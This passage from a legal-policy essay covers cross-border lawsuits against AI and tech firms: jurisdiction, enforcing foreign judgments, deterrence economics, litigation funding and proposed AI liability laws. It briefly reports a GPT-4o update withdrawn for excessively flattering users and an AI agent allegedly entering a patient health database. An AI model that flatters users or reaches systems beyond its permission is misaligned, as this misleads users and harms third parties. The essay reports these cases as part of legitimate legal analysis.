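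The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) thinks the judge made mistakes, including not discussing two later decisions of Canada's Supreme Court that, in his view, require a physical presence before a company counts as doing business in a province. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). By then publishers had also sued Anthropic in Ontario.

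The publishers may still lose, because Kimmel did not decide whether Canadian copyright law covers training done in another country. On 24 November 2026 Canada's Federal Court struck out an authors' class action against Meta because the company had trained its Llama models in the United States, as Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports.

People injured by a chatbot should have less trouble suing in their own country. In *Moran v. Pyle* (1973), an electrician in Saskatchewan died from an electric shock while removing a light bulb made in Ontario. The manufacturer had no property or staff in Saskatchewan. Canada's Supreme Court nevertheless held that the wrong had occurred there, because a manufacturer should expect to answer for a dangerous product wherever people will foreseeably use it. A Canadian court could easily apply this reasoning to ChatGPT.

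Canadian courts do not always have jurisdiction over foreign companies. In a case against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a customer's occasional use of Coinbase's website from Ontario did not give the court jurisdiction over the foreign companies, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains. British Columbia's Court of Appeal has held that a foreign company's relationship with other defendants is not enough by itself to establish jurisdiction, according to Blakes' *Connections Matter* (2026). But the same court has applied the province's privacy law to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that operated online in the province.

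### Is OpenAI contradicting itself?

In Ontario, OpenAI wanted the case to go to the United States. In California, it wants the Tumbler Ridge cases to go to Canada.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because courts choose the forum separately for each dispute. Copyright law is territorial, so where OpenAI copied the articles may determine whether it broke Canadian law. The Tumbler Ridge cases, by contrast, are about deaths and injuries in British Columbia.

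OpenAI's arguments about the importance of its own conduct are harder to reconcile. In Ontario it stressed that the conduct took place outside the province. The Tumbler Ridge families also complain mainly about decisions made outside Canada, yet in California OpenAI gives little weight to where it made them. It also denied doing business in Ontario, whereas its Californian motion depends on British Columbia's courts being available. OpenAI can avoid a direct contradiction by agreeing to British Columbia's jurisdiction for these cases only, but that agreement wouldn't help a Canadian harmed by ChatGPT next year.

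The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can use the Ontario case to suggest that OpenAI prefers whichever country plaintiffs did not choose. But they probably can't hold OpenAI to the position it took in Ontario. American courts sometimes stop a party from contradicting its position in an earlier case, but usually only if the earlier court accepted that position, and the Ontario courts rejected OpenAI's.

### Meta in Kenya

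Kenya's High Court has gone further than the Ontario court by agreeing to hear a claim about killings in a third country. Abrham Meareg petitioned the Kenyan court in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, a former Amnesty International researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research group. They say Facebook's recommendation system promoted violent posts during the war in northern Ethiopia. Abrham's father, Meareg Amare, taught at a university in Ethiopia. Attackers killed him outside his home in 2021 after Facebook posts revealed where he lived and falsely accused him of corruption and of helping Tigrayan rebels, according to Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement*. The petitioners want Meta to set up two funds for victims, worth £1.8 billion in total, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025), whose reporting the petition cites.

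Meta argued that Kenyan courts have no power over a company that is not registered in Kenya. Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected this on 3 April 2025. He based jurisdiction on the work of content moderators in Kenya, according to Capital FM, a Nairobi broadcaster. Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025) explains that the case then went to Kenya's Chief Justice, who had to appoint a panel of judges to hear it, and that Meta asked for permission to appeal. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no ruling on whether Meta is liable.

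The content moderators have sued Meta in Kenya too. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Meta and its contractor Sama over psychological injury and working conditions. About 185 moderators brought a second case in 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and made them redundant. They say the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta's next contractor refused to hire them. Meta replied that it did not employ the moderators and was not based in Kenya. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected its objections in both cases in September 2024. A Kenyan psychiatrist later diagnosed more than 140 of the moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither case appears to have reached a final judgment.

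Suing in Kenya gives Meareg a large advantage because a Kenyan court has no reason to apply Section 230. The Rohingya women made a similar complaint about Facebook's algorithm in California and lost because of that law. But if Meareg wins, Meta may raise Section 230 when he tries to collect in California.

### Collecting in the United States

Suppose a Kenyan court orders a Californian developer to pay an injured user $2 million. If the developer has a Kenyan bank account, or Kenyan companies owe it money for its services, the court may be able to take the money from the account or those companies. Otherwise the user has to ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment, which would let her collect it much like a local one.

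Recognition is mostly a matter of state law. Most states, including California and Delaware, have adopted one of two model statutes, dating from 1962 and 2005. They cover final judgments for a sum of money, but not fines, and the American judge does not retry the case. An order to change an algorithm would fall outside them. Under California's version, the judge must refuse if the foreign country's courts are not impartial or do not give due process, or if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant or the type of case. The judge can also refuse for other reasons, for example:

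- The developer did not hear about the suit in time to defend itself.
- The winner used fraud that stopped the developer from presenting its case.
- There is substantial doubt about the integrity of the court that gave the judgment.
- The judgment conflicts with an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere.
- The judgment is repugnant to the public policy of California or the United States.

A developer with no office in Kenya would probably start by disputing the Kenyan court's jurisdiction. California's judges ask whether the foreign court had jurisdiction both under its own law and by the standards California uses when it hears cases against outsiders. Those standards now favour people harmed online. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit let a Californian sue a Canadian company in California because it had allegedly put tracking software on his phone while he was shopping online.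 A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions in Kenya would struggle to argue that Kenya should have less power over it than California had over Shopify. It would have a better argument if it had only released a model's weights and somebody in Kenya had downloaded them.

The exception for agreements could defeat many chatbot users because of the terms they accepted, but not a bystander like Maya Gebala.

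A foreign rule can differ from California's without being repugnant, but American courts take free speech very seriously. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. A federal judge in California ruled the next year that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing the order. The Ninth Circuit later overturned that decision without settling the free speech question. Since 2010 a federal statute has also barred American courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that are inconsistent with the First Amendment or Section 230. The statute does not cover negligence, but Meta could argue that the same policy should apply to a Kenyan judgment about Facebook posts. OpenAI could make a free speech argument about a chatbot's replies.

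### Collecting in England

English common law is stricter about jurisdiction. The claimant sues on the foreign judgment as a debt, and English judges will enforce it only if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the suit began, had agreed to that country's jurisdiction or took part in the case.

The leading decision, *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), again involves Cape, the asbestos company. Workers at a factory in Tyler, Texas, had handled asbestos from Cape's South African mines. Cape ignored their second group of suits, and a federal court in Texas awarded 206 workers about $15.7 million. The English Court of Appeal refused to enforce the judgment. Cape had sold its asbestos in the United States through a separate marketing subsidiary, and the court held that the subsidiary's presence there did not count as Cape's own. A British developer that offers a chatbot in Kenya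 only through the internet could also ignore a Kenyan suit and keep its English assets safe.

A 1920 statute allows an English court to register judgments from Kenya and various other Commonwealth countries. It cannot do so if the developer neither carried on business in the country nor took part in the case. Whether offering an online service there counts as carrying on business is debatable, and an English judge might be more cautious about this than Kimmel was in Ontario.

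### The Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is a treaty under which countries enforce each other's civil judgments. It came into force between Ukraine and the EU countries other than Denmark on 1 September 2023, according to the specialist blog Conflict of Laws, and for the UK on 1 July 2025. Weller (2024) explains in *The Jurisdictional Filters* that the convention applies only to enforcing one member country's judgments in another, and that it is not retroactive.

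The enforcing court must check whether the case had one of the links listed in Article 5 to the country that gave the judgment. For a death or physical injury, Article 5(1)(j) is met if "the act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in that country, regardless of where the victim suffered the harm.

Suppose a developer builds a model in California and has no office in Kenya. A man in Nairobi follows the model's advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, is badly injured, and wins damages in a Kenyan court. If the Convention applied between Kenya and the United States, he would argue that the act directly causing the harm was giving him the advice, and that this happened in Nairobi, where he received it. The developer would reply that it designed, trained and released the model in California, and that the answer came from a server outside Kenya. The developer probably has the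 better argument, because Article 5(1)(j) distinguishes the place of the act from the place of the harm, and the man's reading would nearly remove that distinction. His case would be stronger if the developer had staff in Kenya who ignored his earlier complaints, because that omission would have occurred there.

If a chatbot instead helps a user in Nairobi plan a stabbing, the act that directly causes the injury is the stabbing, which happens in Kenya. The victim could argue that this satisfies Article 5(1)(j), because the words quoted above do not specify whose act it must be.

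The developer would answer that the provision must refer to the defendant's own act, because the provision is meant to test the defendant's link with the country.

Under Article 5, a judgment also qualifies if the developer argued the case on its merits without contesting jurisdiction, or if the claim arose from the work of its local branch. A separately incorporated subsidiary is not a branch. The Convention excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, so it would not cover the Ontario publishers' copyright claims. Its reference to physical injury may also exclude someone who suffers only a mental breakdown. Courts can refuse to enforce punitive damages.

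For now the Nairobi example is hypothetical, because neither Kenya nor the United States appears to be bound by the Convention. The United States signed it in March 2022 but does not seem to have ratified it. It signed a related Hague treaty on choice-of-court agreements in 2009 and has apparently not ratified that either. Ratification might not help injured people much, because California's statute is already more generous on jurisdiction and the Convention generally lets countries keep such rules.

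The same problem already affects British developers. The UK and Spain are both bound by the Convention, but if Stability AI built a model in London and it injured someone in Spain, the company could say that the relevant act took place in London. The victim might find it safer to sue in England from the start.

### The judgment against Chevron

The dispute between Texaco, later part of Chevron, and residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon shows how badly a case can go after an American court sends it abroad. A Texaco subsidiary ran oil fields there from the 1960s until 1990 and released contaminated water into streams and unlined pits. In 1993 residents sued Texaco in New York on behalf of about 30,000 people.

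Texaco praised Ecuador's courts and asked the judge to send the case there. He dismissed it in 1996, but an appeals court revived it in 1998 because Texaco had not agreed to Ecuador's jurisdiction. Texaco then agreed, the judge dismissed the case again, and the appeals court upheld his decision in 2002. Texaco had also promised to pay a final Ecuadorian judgment, but kept the right to challenge it under New York's recognition statute.

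Residents sued Chevron over pollution in the Ecuadorian town of Lago Agrio in 2003. Chevron said that Texaco's subsidiary had cleaned up its share, that Ecuador's government had released it from further claims, and that the state oil company was responsible for the rest. In February 2011 the court awarded about $8.6 billion in damages and another 10% for the group representing the residents. It also ordered punitive damages unless Chevron apologised, but Chevron refused. Ecuador's highest court removed the punitive damages in 2013, leaving about $9.5 billion.

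Chevron had hardly any assets in Ecuador and refused to pay. It had already sued the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in New York. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan found in March 2014 that Donziger's team had obtained the judgment by fraud. He concluded that they had secretly had consultants write the report of a supposedly neutral court expert, had written the judgment themselves, and had promised the Ecuadorian judge $500,000. Donziger denied the bribery. Chevron was paying the main witness to it, a former Ecuadorian judge who later admitted exaggerating some of what he had said. But Kaplan also had documentary evidence, including passages in the judgment that matched the legal team's unfiled internal papers. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 2016, and an international arbitration tribunal also found fraud in 2018.

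Kaplan barred Donziger and the residents' representatives from enforcing the judgment in the United States or profiting from it anywhere. He did not decide whether Texaco had polluted the Amazon.

The residents also tried to collect in Canada, Brazil and Argentina. Canada's Supreme Court allowed them to bring the claim in Ontario in 2015, but in 2018 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that Chevron's Canadian subsidiary did not have to pay its parent's debt. Courts in Brazil and Argentina rejected their claims. More than 30 years after first suing in New York, the residents do not appear to have collected anything from Chevron on the judgment.

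The fraud makes this case unusual, and a judgment from British Columbia would be much easier to enforce against OpenAI. OpenAI would have little basis to contest the jurisdiction of a court it had asked to hear the case, and American judges respect Canadian courts. People from countries with weaker courts face a greater risk that their judgments won't be enforced. *Forum Non Conveniens and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (Whytock and Robertson, 2011) points out that American judges apply a lenient standard to foreign courts when they dismiss a case so it can be heard abroad, and a stricter one when the winner asks them to enforce the judgment. Victims can therefore be sent to a court whose judgment can't be enforced in the United States.

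A judge can reduce this risk by dismissing the case only if the developer promises to pay any final judgment, as Judge Keenan tried to do in the Bhopal case. But Texaco's promise still let the company use New York's recognition law against the residents, so such a condition would protect victims properly only if it also limited the objections the developer could raise later.

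## Do such suits change how companies behave, and would they change how AI is developed?

If companies expect most foreign claims to end like the Ecuadorians' case against Chevron, they have little financial reason to prevent harm abroad. According to the theory of deterrence, a company will pay for a precaution if it costs less than the damages the company would otherwise expect to pay. A company that expected to pay for only a small part of the harm it caused would therefore take only the cheapest precautions, even if others would cost less than the harm they would prevent.

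### How much of the harm does a developer pay for?

The figures in this example are illustrative. A flaw in a model does $500 million of harm to 1,000 people abroad, and 20% of them sue. The home court keeps half of their cases, 40% of those plaintiffs win, and the winners receive half of what a local victim would get. The last column of the table shows the same harm to people in the developer's own country, who face no forum dispute and get full damages.

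| | Victims abroad | Victims at home |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $500 million | $500 million |
| Harm to the 20% who sue | $100 million | $100 million |
| Harm in cases the home court keeps | $50 million | $100 million |
| Harm to the 40% who win | $20 million | $40 million |
| **Damages the developer expects to pay** | **$10 million** | **$40 million** |
| **Share of the harm** | **2%** | **8%** |

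Suppose the developer could have found the flaw with $15 million of extra testing. If it cared only about damages, it would do the testing to protect people at home but not to protect people abroad.

Deadlines, arbitration clauses and lawyers' fees affect how many victims sue. Forum non conveniens determines how many cases the home court keeps. The law on duty of care, defects and causation affects how many plaintiffs win, and choice of law affects how much they get. The company's expected cost is the product of these four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the cost, and a complete defence such as Section 230 reduces it to zero.

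The example leaves out delay, which helps the developer. At 8% interest a year, $10 million due in ten years costs about $4.6 million today. It also leaves out the developer's own legal costs, which it pays even if it wins. If the suits cost $20 million to defend, those costs would deter it more than the damages. If the same flaw also injures people at home, the developer has to count its liability for both groups, so the discount on foreign harm matters most when only foreigners are harmed.

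### What past claims have cost

In August 2006 a contractor dumped toxic waste around Abidjan, in Ivory Coast, from a ship that the commodity trader Trafigura had chartered. About 30,000 residents sued Trafigura in London. In September 2009 they accepted £30 million, or about £1,000 each, and Trafigura did not admit liability. A joint statement said that experts had been unable to link the waste to deaths, miscarriages or other serious injuries. Earlier that month, Trafigura had obtained an injunction to keep secret a 2006 draft report in which a consultant told the company's lawyers that such waste could severely damage people's health. Trafigura called the report preliminary and inaccurate.

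The residents' lawyers then claimed about £105 million in costs from Trafigura, more than three times the compensation. Part of the compensation disappeared in Ivory Coast, and around 6,000 people did not receive their share.

Shell's settlement with Bodo, a fishing community in the Niger Delta, was more generous. Two spills from a Shell pipeline polluted Bodo's creeks in 2008. According to the community's lawyers, Shell first offered the whole community £4,000. After 15,600 people sued in London, Shell's Nigerian subsidiary agreed in January 2015 to pay them £35 million, about £2,200 each, and to give the community another £20 million. The subsidiary had accepted responsibility for the spills but disputed their size, and during the case it admitted its original estimate was too low. The settlement established nothing about the parent company, which the claimants had dropped from the case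 once the subsidiary agreed to appear in England.

| Case | Time from suit to outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trafigura | About 3 years | £30 million settlement |
| Bodo | About 3 years | £55 million settlement |
| Dyson | About 4 years | Settlement, sum not published |
| Vedanta | More than 5 years | Settlement, sum not published |
| Chiquita | 17 years | $38.3 million verdict, under appeal |
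| CACI | 18 years | Nothing, after a $42 million verdict |

These are among the best-known cases, so they probably overstate how often companies pay. Dyson and Vedanta, which both settled, have not said which allegations worried them, so a developer can't learn from either case how much supervision would have been enough.

Share prices give a better idea of what investors think such suits cost. *Measuring the Economic Effect of Alien Tort Statute Liability* (Christensen and Hausman, 2016) examined share prices around the *Kiobel* ruling, which stopped foreigners from suing under the statute over abuses entirely outside the United States. Shares in oil and mining companies based outside the United States rose more than the market's general movement would predict. Shares in similar American companies, which mostly still faced suits under the statute, did not. The foreign companies' shares had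 also gained on the earlier day when the Supreme Court asked for new arguments about harm abroad. Mining companies with subsidiaries in countries with poor human rights records gained the most.

Investors evidently thought that the threat of suits had been costing these companies money. Such a cost is necessary for deterrence, but it doesn't show that managers had been taking more care. They may have treated lawsuits as one more expense of working in a dangerous country.

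Evidence about conduct is much thinner and comes mostly from individual cases. Dozens of Kenyans sued the British company Camellia over killings, rapes and beatings that they blamed on guards at its subsidiary's farm. Tesco stopped buying the farm's avocados in October 2020. Camellia settled in February 2021 for up to £4.6 million, and the subsidiary agreed to set up a complaints procedure and hire safety marshals, most of them women. The suit very probably caused these changes, because they were part of the settlement, but losing Tesco's business may have worried Camellia more than the damages did.

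A company can also respond by leaving the country. In March 2025 Shell sold its Nigerian subsidiary to a group of mainly Nigerian companies. Shell had other reasons to sell, including theft from its pipelines, but claims over spills under the new owners will be harder to bring in an English court. An AI developer could block users in a risky country. Those users would be safer from its model, but they would lose any benefit from it and might switch to a less careful competitor.

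Richer plaintiffs have had more effect on the spyware company NSO. Berger thinks suits by technology companies, which have had limited success, could supplement regulation. In WhatsApp's case, an American judge held NSO liable. She reduced the jury's punitive award from about $167 million to $4 million, but in October 2025 she also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. The order protected people abroad who could not have won it themselves. But technology companies sue when somebody attacks their own systems, so they are unlikely to sue on behalf of people harmed by a chatbot.

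### Who pays for the suits?

American lawyers who work on contingency usually take a third or more of the award, so a low limit on damages can keep a claim from reaching a judge.

In England, too, lawyers can agree to charge nothing unless they win, but since 2013 their clients have had to pay the extra fee for winning out of their own damages, which foreign law may keep low. Clients also risk having to pay the other side's costs, so large groups often need insurance and a funder, an outside investor that pays for the case in return for part of the proceeds. The American investment firm Gramercy, for instance, lent more than $500 million to the law firm that represented the Mariana dam victims. Funders often look for likely damages of about ten times the budget. At Bodo's £2,200 a person, a case that cost £5 million to run would need around 23,000 claimants, so a funder would have no interest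 in a single Kenyan injured by a chatbot.

The UK Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *PACCAR* made this kind of funding riskier. The court classed agreements that give the funder a percentage of the damages as "damages-based agreements", which must follow strict regulations (Tyler 2026, *Litigation Funding Agreements*). Most existing agreements did not follow those regulations, so they became unenforceable. Many funders switched to charging a multiple of their investment, which the Court of Appeal approved in July 2025.

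The uncertainty still seems to have put funders off. Legal Futures' *Second time lucky as government agrees to reverse PACCAR* cites research that blamed the ruling for a collapse in new collective actions at the Competition Appeal Tribunal, to three in 2025. That tribunal handles competition claims, so the figure is only indirect evidence about injury cases.

A bill to reverse *PACCAR* failed to pass before the 2024 election. The government promised another in December 2025 but left it out of its programme for the new parliamentary session (Akin, *UK Government Omits PACCAR Fix From 2026 King's Speech*, 2026). In September the justice minister Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that funding is "often the only option people have to bring a claim" as a group, but could not give a date for the reform (Rose, *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*, 2026). Barrister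 Magazine's *Litigation Funding, PACCAR, and the Battle for Access to Justice* warns that the reform may cover only future funding agreements, which would leave defendants free to challenge existing ones.

In the United States, a House bill, H.R. 2675, would ban foreign governments' investment funds from backing American lawsuits and make other overseas investors disclose their role, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Lament 'Anti-Foreign' Litigation Funding Push in US* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and nearly 200 other organisations urged the House to pass it in November. If it became law, a country too weak to regulate an American developer might also be unable to pay for its citizens to sue one. The bill would presumably not stop a government from suing in its own name, as British Columbia is doing against OpenAI.

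At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has joined the campaign for more disclosure of litigation funding. Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule* lists it with Amazon, Walmart and the insurer Chubb among businesses that asked the US federal judiciary to tighten its rules. Disclosure can reveal conflicts of interest, but a defendant can also learn from it how long its opponent can afford to continue.

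### Pressure without a judgment

A suit can hurt a company long before a verdict. Livshiz, Harkness and George (2026), in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, point out that ATS cases were expensive to defend and could last for years whatever their merits. They expect campaigners to rely more on bad publicity, investors and sanctions now that the Cisco ruling has blocked most such cases. Their firm advises multinationals, so it has a commercial interest in warning them, but Camellia's loss of Tesco's business shows that companies can suffer this kind of harm.

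Discovery makes bad publicity more likely. An internal email about an ignored warning can do more damage than the original accusation, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs obtained an order to publish the shooter's chat logs even though they had won nothing else. Managers might be more careful if they risk disclosure, but they might also write less down, which would leave safety staff with poorer records to learn from.

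Insurers can turn a small chance of a huge judgment into a yearly premium. If they charge less to developers that test their models well, developers have a reason to test before anyone sues. But this works only if insurers will cover the risk, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A rich developer without insurance still has its own money at stake, but a small one may go bankrupt instead of paying the judgment.

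### Have lawsuits made AI products safer?

Two developers announced changes almost as soon as bereaved parents sued them. Character Technologies announced extra protections for minors in October 2024, on the day Sewell Setzer's mother sued. OpenAI acknowledged on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. About a week later it announced parental controls, which it launched at the end of September.

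The suits probably affected the timing of the changes, but other pressures make it hard to show that the suits caused them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI, Character Technologies and other companies about the effects of chatbots on children. California passed a law on companion chatbots the following month, and Character Technologies then announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In August 2025 Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers after a Reuters investigation and questions from senators, apparently without facing a comparable lawsuit.

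OpenAI has also changed its products before anyone sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. In late February 2026, about two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for contacting the police. It said it would have reported the shooter's account under the new rules, and the Gebalas sued in March. OpenAI may have expected to be sued, but it was already facing public anger and the threat of Canadian regulation.

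Setzer's and Raine's parents are American, but OpenAI also offered its parental controls to users abroad. This supports the US Supreme Court's assumption in *Piper* that domestic lawsuits can protect people in other countries, at least when everyone uses the same product.

A copyright case had a clearer effect. In 2025, about a year after authors first sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries, the company agreed to pay them $1.5 billion and destroy the copies. American copyright law sets a minimum payment for each work, even if the author lost no money, and a single class action covered nearly 500,000 works. People injured by chatbots, by contrast, usually have to sue one by one and prove their losses.

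### Could tort law help prevent an AI catastrophe?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who previously worked mostly on climate change, thinks lawsuits could do much more. Advanced AI resembles pollution because a developer keeps the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals with this problem directly. A developer that must pay for accidents has to work out for itself which precautions to take, rather than leaving this to a regulator, which usually knows less about the developer's models.

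In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developers should be strictly liable for the harm that advanced models cause, like people who use dynamite or keep a tiger. These people must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable care. Courts could extend this rule to AI without new legislation, because it already covers uncommon activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. The rule fits an experimental AI agent better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, which a judge probably wouldn't consider uncommon.

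The worst disasters are a problem for any system of compensation, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there might be nobody left to sue it. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging for that risk earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. Suppose a release has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, which makes the expected harm $100 million. If the same weakness will probably cause four smaller accidents that victims can sue over, each award should include an extra $25 million. Weil would also require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

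American law would have to change before courts could do this reliably. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so an honest mistake would not qualify. The US Constitution also limits them. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use them to punish a company for injuring people outside the case. The judge in WhatsApp's suit against NSO reduced the punitive award to nine times the compensation. In the worked example, punitive damages at that ratio would raise the expected cost of harm abroad from $10 million to $100 million, which is still only a fifth of the harm.

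Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the large danger. In the discussion under Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the reply to this objection is that the extra damages should depend on how closely the two risks are connected. The award should be high if the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. A jury would need reliable evidence about that connection and about the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about both.

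Tort law also does little about harm that is spread thinly. If a model's errors cost 50 million people $10 each, the total is the same $500 million as in the worked example, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $10. A class action can help in a domestic case, but arbitration clauses often prevent one, and a class of people from a hundred countries would raise questions about the law of each one.

Hindsight can also make jurors too harsh. If they know that a user killed someone, they may think his messages were an obvious warning, even though reviewers saw them among many others that led to nothing. Fear of such verdicts could push developers to report harmless people to the police. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether the reviewers were careless, but developers would have to pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and some may withdraw useful products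 as a result.

Some critics object to letting American courts set AI policy for the whole world. A San Francisco jury hears from the injured person but not from the millions who benefit from the model, and its verdict may change how a chatbot answers people in Kenya who had no say in it. Another jury may reach the opposite conclusion. These are good reasons for judges to be cautious about ordering changes to a model. They are weaker objections to damages, because damages leave the developer to decide what to change, and developers already make decisions that affect users worldwide without consulting them.

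Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whom Weil was replying to, think tort law should mainly fill gaps until regulation is in place. The worked example supports their view when victims are abroad, because a regulator can require a $15 million test without waiting for foreigners to find lawyers. But an American regulator answers to American politicians, who have little reason to insist on safety tests in Burmese, so a Burmese victim with a lawyer may be the only person who will raise the issue.

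### Which legal changes would matter most?

Most of the American bills would affect how often plaintiffs win. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let individuals sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). PolicyRisk adds that courts could infer a defect from some kinds of incident, which would help victims without access to internal records. Senators from both parties support the bill, but it will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Its sponsor, Dick Durbin, is leaving the Senate at the same time.

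Other proposals concern AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable when agents hack into computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Congresswoman Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). If Congress let victims abroad sue, either proposal could help people such as the Australian patients whose health database an agent allegedly entered.

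The Trump administration has also said it favours liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to lead to disputes over who should pay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that existing law covers AI agents acting on their own. Yet a federal policy framework described in The Fulcrum would protect developers when a third party misuses their tools. Such a law could defeat Maya Gebala's claim wherever the court decided to hear it.

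Congress may also override state law, on which nearly all the current suits depend. A House draft from June 2026 would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. General negligence law does not target AI, so the bill would probably leave it in force. But a developer could argue that a verdict about how it trained a model amounts to a state rule on development. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about medical devices.

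The same draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Victims could use the audit reports as evidence even without a new right to sue. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte have since introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.

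Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for the most advanced developers and a power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the duty would concern catastrophic risks, that the bill would override state AI laws, and that nobody had published its text. If the bill replaced state claims with a duty limited to catastrophic risks, most people injured by chatbots would be worse off. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft has a broader duty to prevent foreseeable harm and may leave general state consumer law in place, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

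Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing their own bills on testing, consumer protection and liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto the bills.

States could act sooner. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has written a template state bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Developers of open models would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from altered versions for five years after the original model's release. The institute's second template bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model and prevent it from arguing that the model acted on its own. Both bills apply specifically to AI developers, so a federal law overriding state AI rules would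 threaten the bills more than it would threaten ordinary negligence law.

None of these American proposals, as reported, would change forum non conveniens. They could raise the share of plaintiffs who win, but judges could still dismiss as many foreign victims' suits in favor of courts abroad as they do now.

Britain has moved slowly on both product liability and human rights. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987 and planned to consult the public in the second half of 2026. If Parliament extended the Act to online software, people injured by a British chatbot might no longer have to prove carelessness, though those outside Europe would still face the limit in *Allen v Depuy*.

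A private member's bill by Baroness Young of Hornsey would have required companies to prevent human rights abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, and allowed victims to sue those that failed to. A parent company could no longer have protected itself by staying out of its subsidiary's business. The bill lapsed at the 2024 election. A parliamentary committee recommended a similar duty in 2025, but the government does not appear to have introduced one.

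The EU has gone furthest with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes AI systems, though only those put on the market after 9 December 2026. Its strict liability covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that her claim is likely to be right. The company can't reduce what it owes by blaming a third person who contributed to the harm, so the directive might also help someone attacked by a chatbot user.

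If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in Europe, so they may not need to sue in California. The directive excludes free and open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity, and developers will probably argue about whether that covers the model weights they give away. The directive does not directly help a victim in Kenya, who will benefit only if developers make the same safety improvements everywhere.
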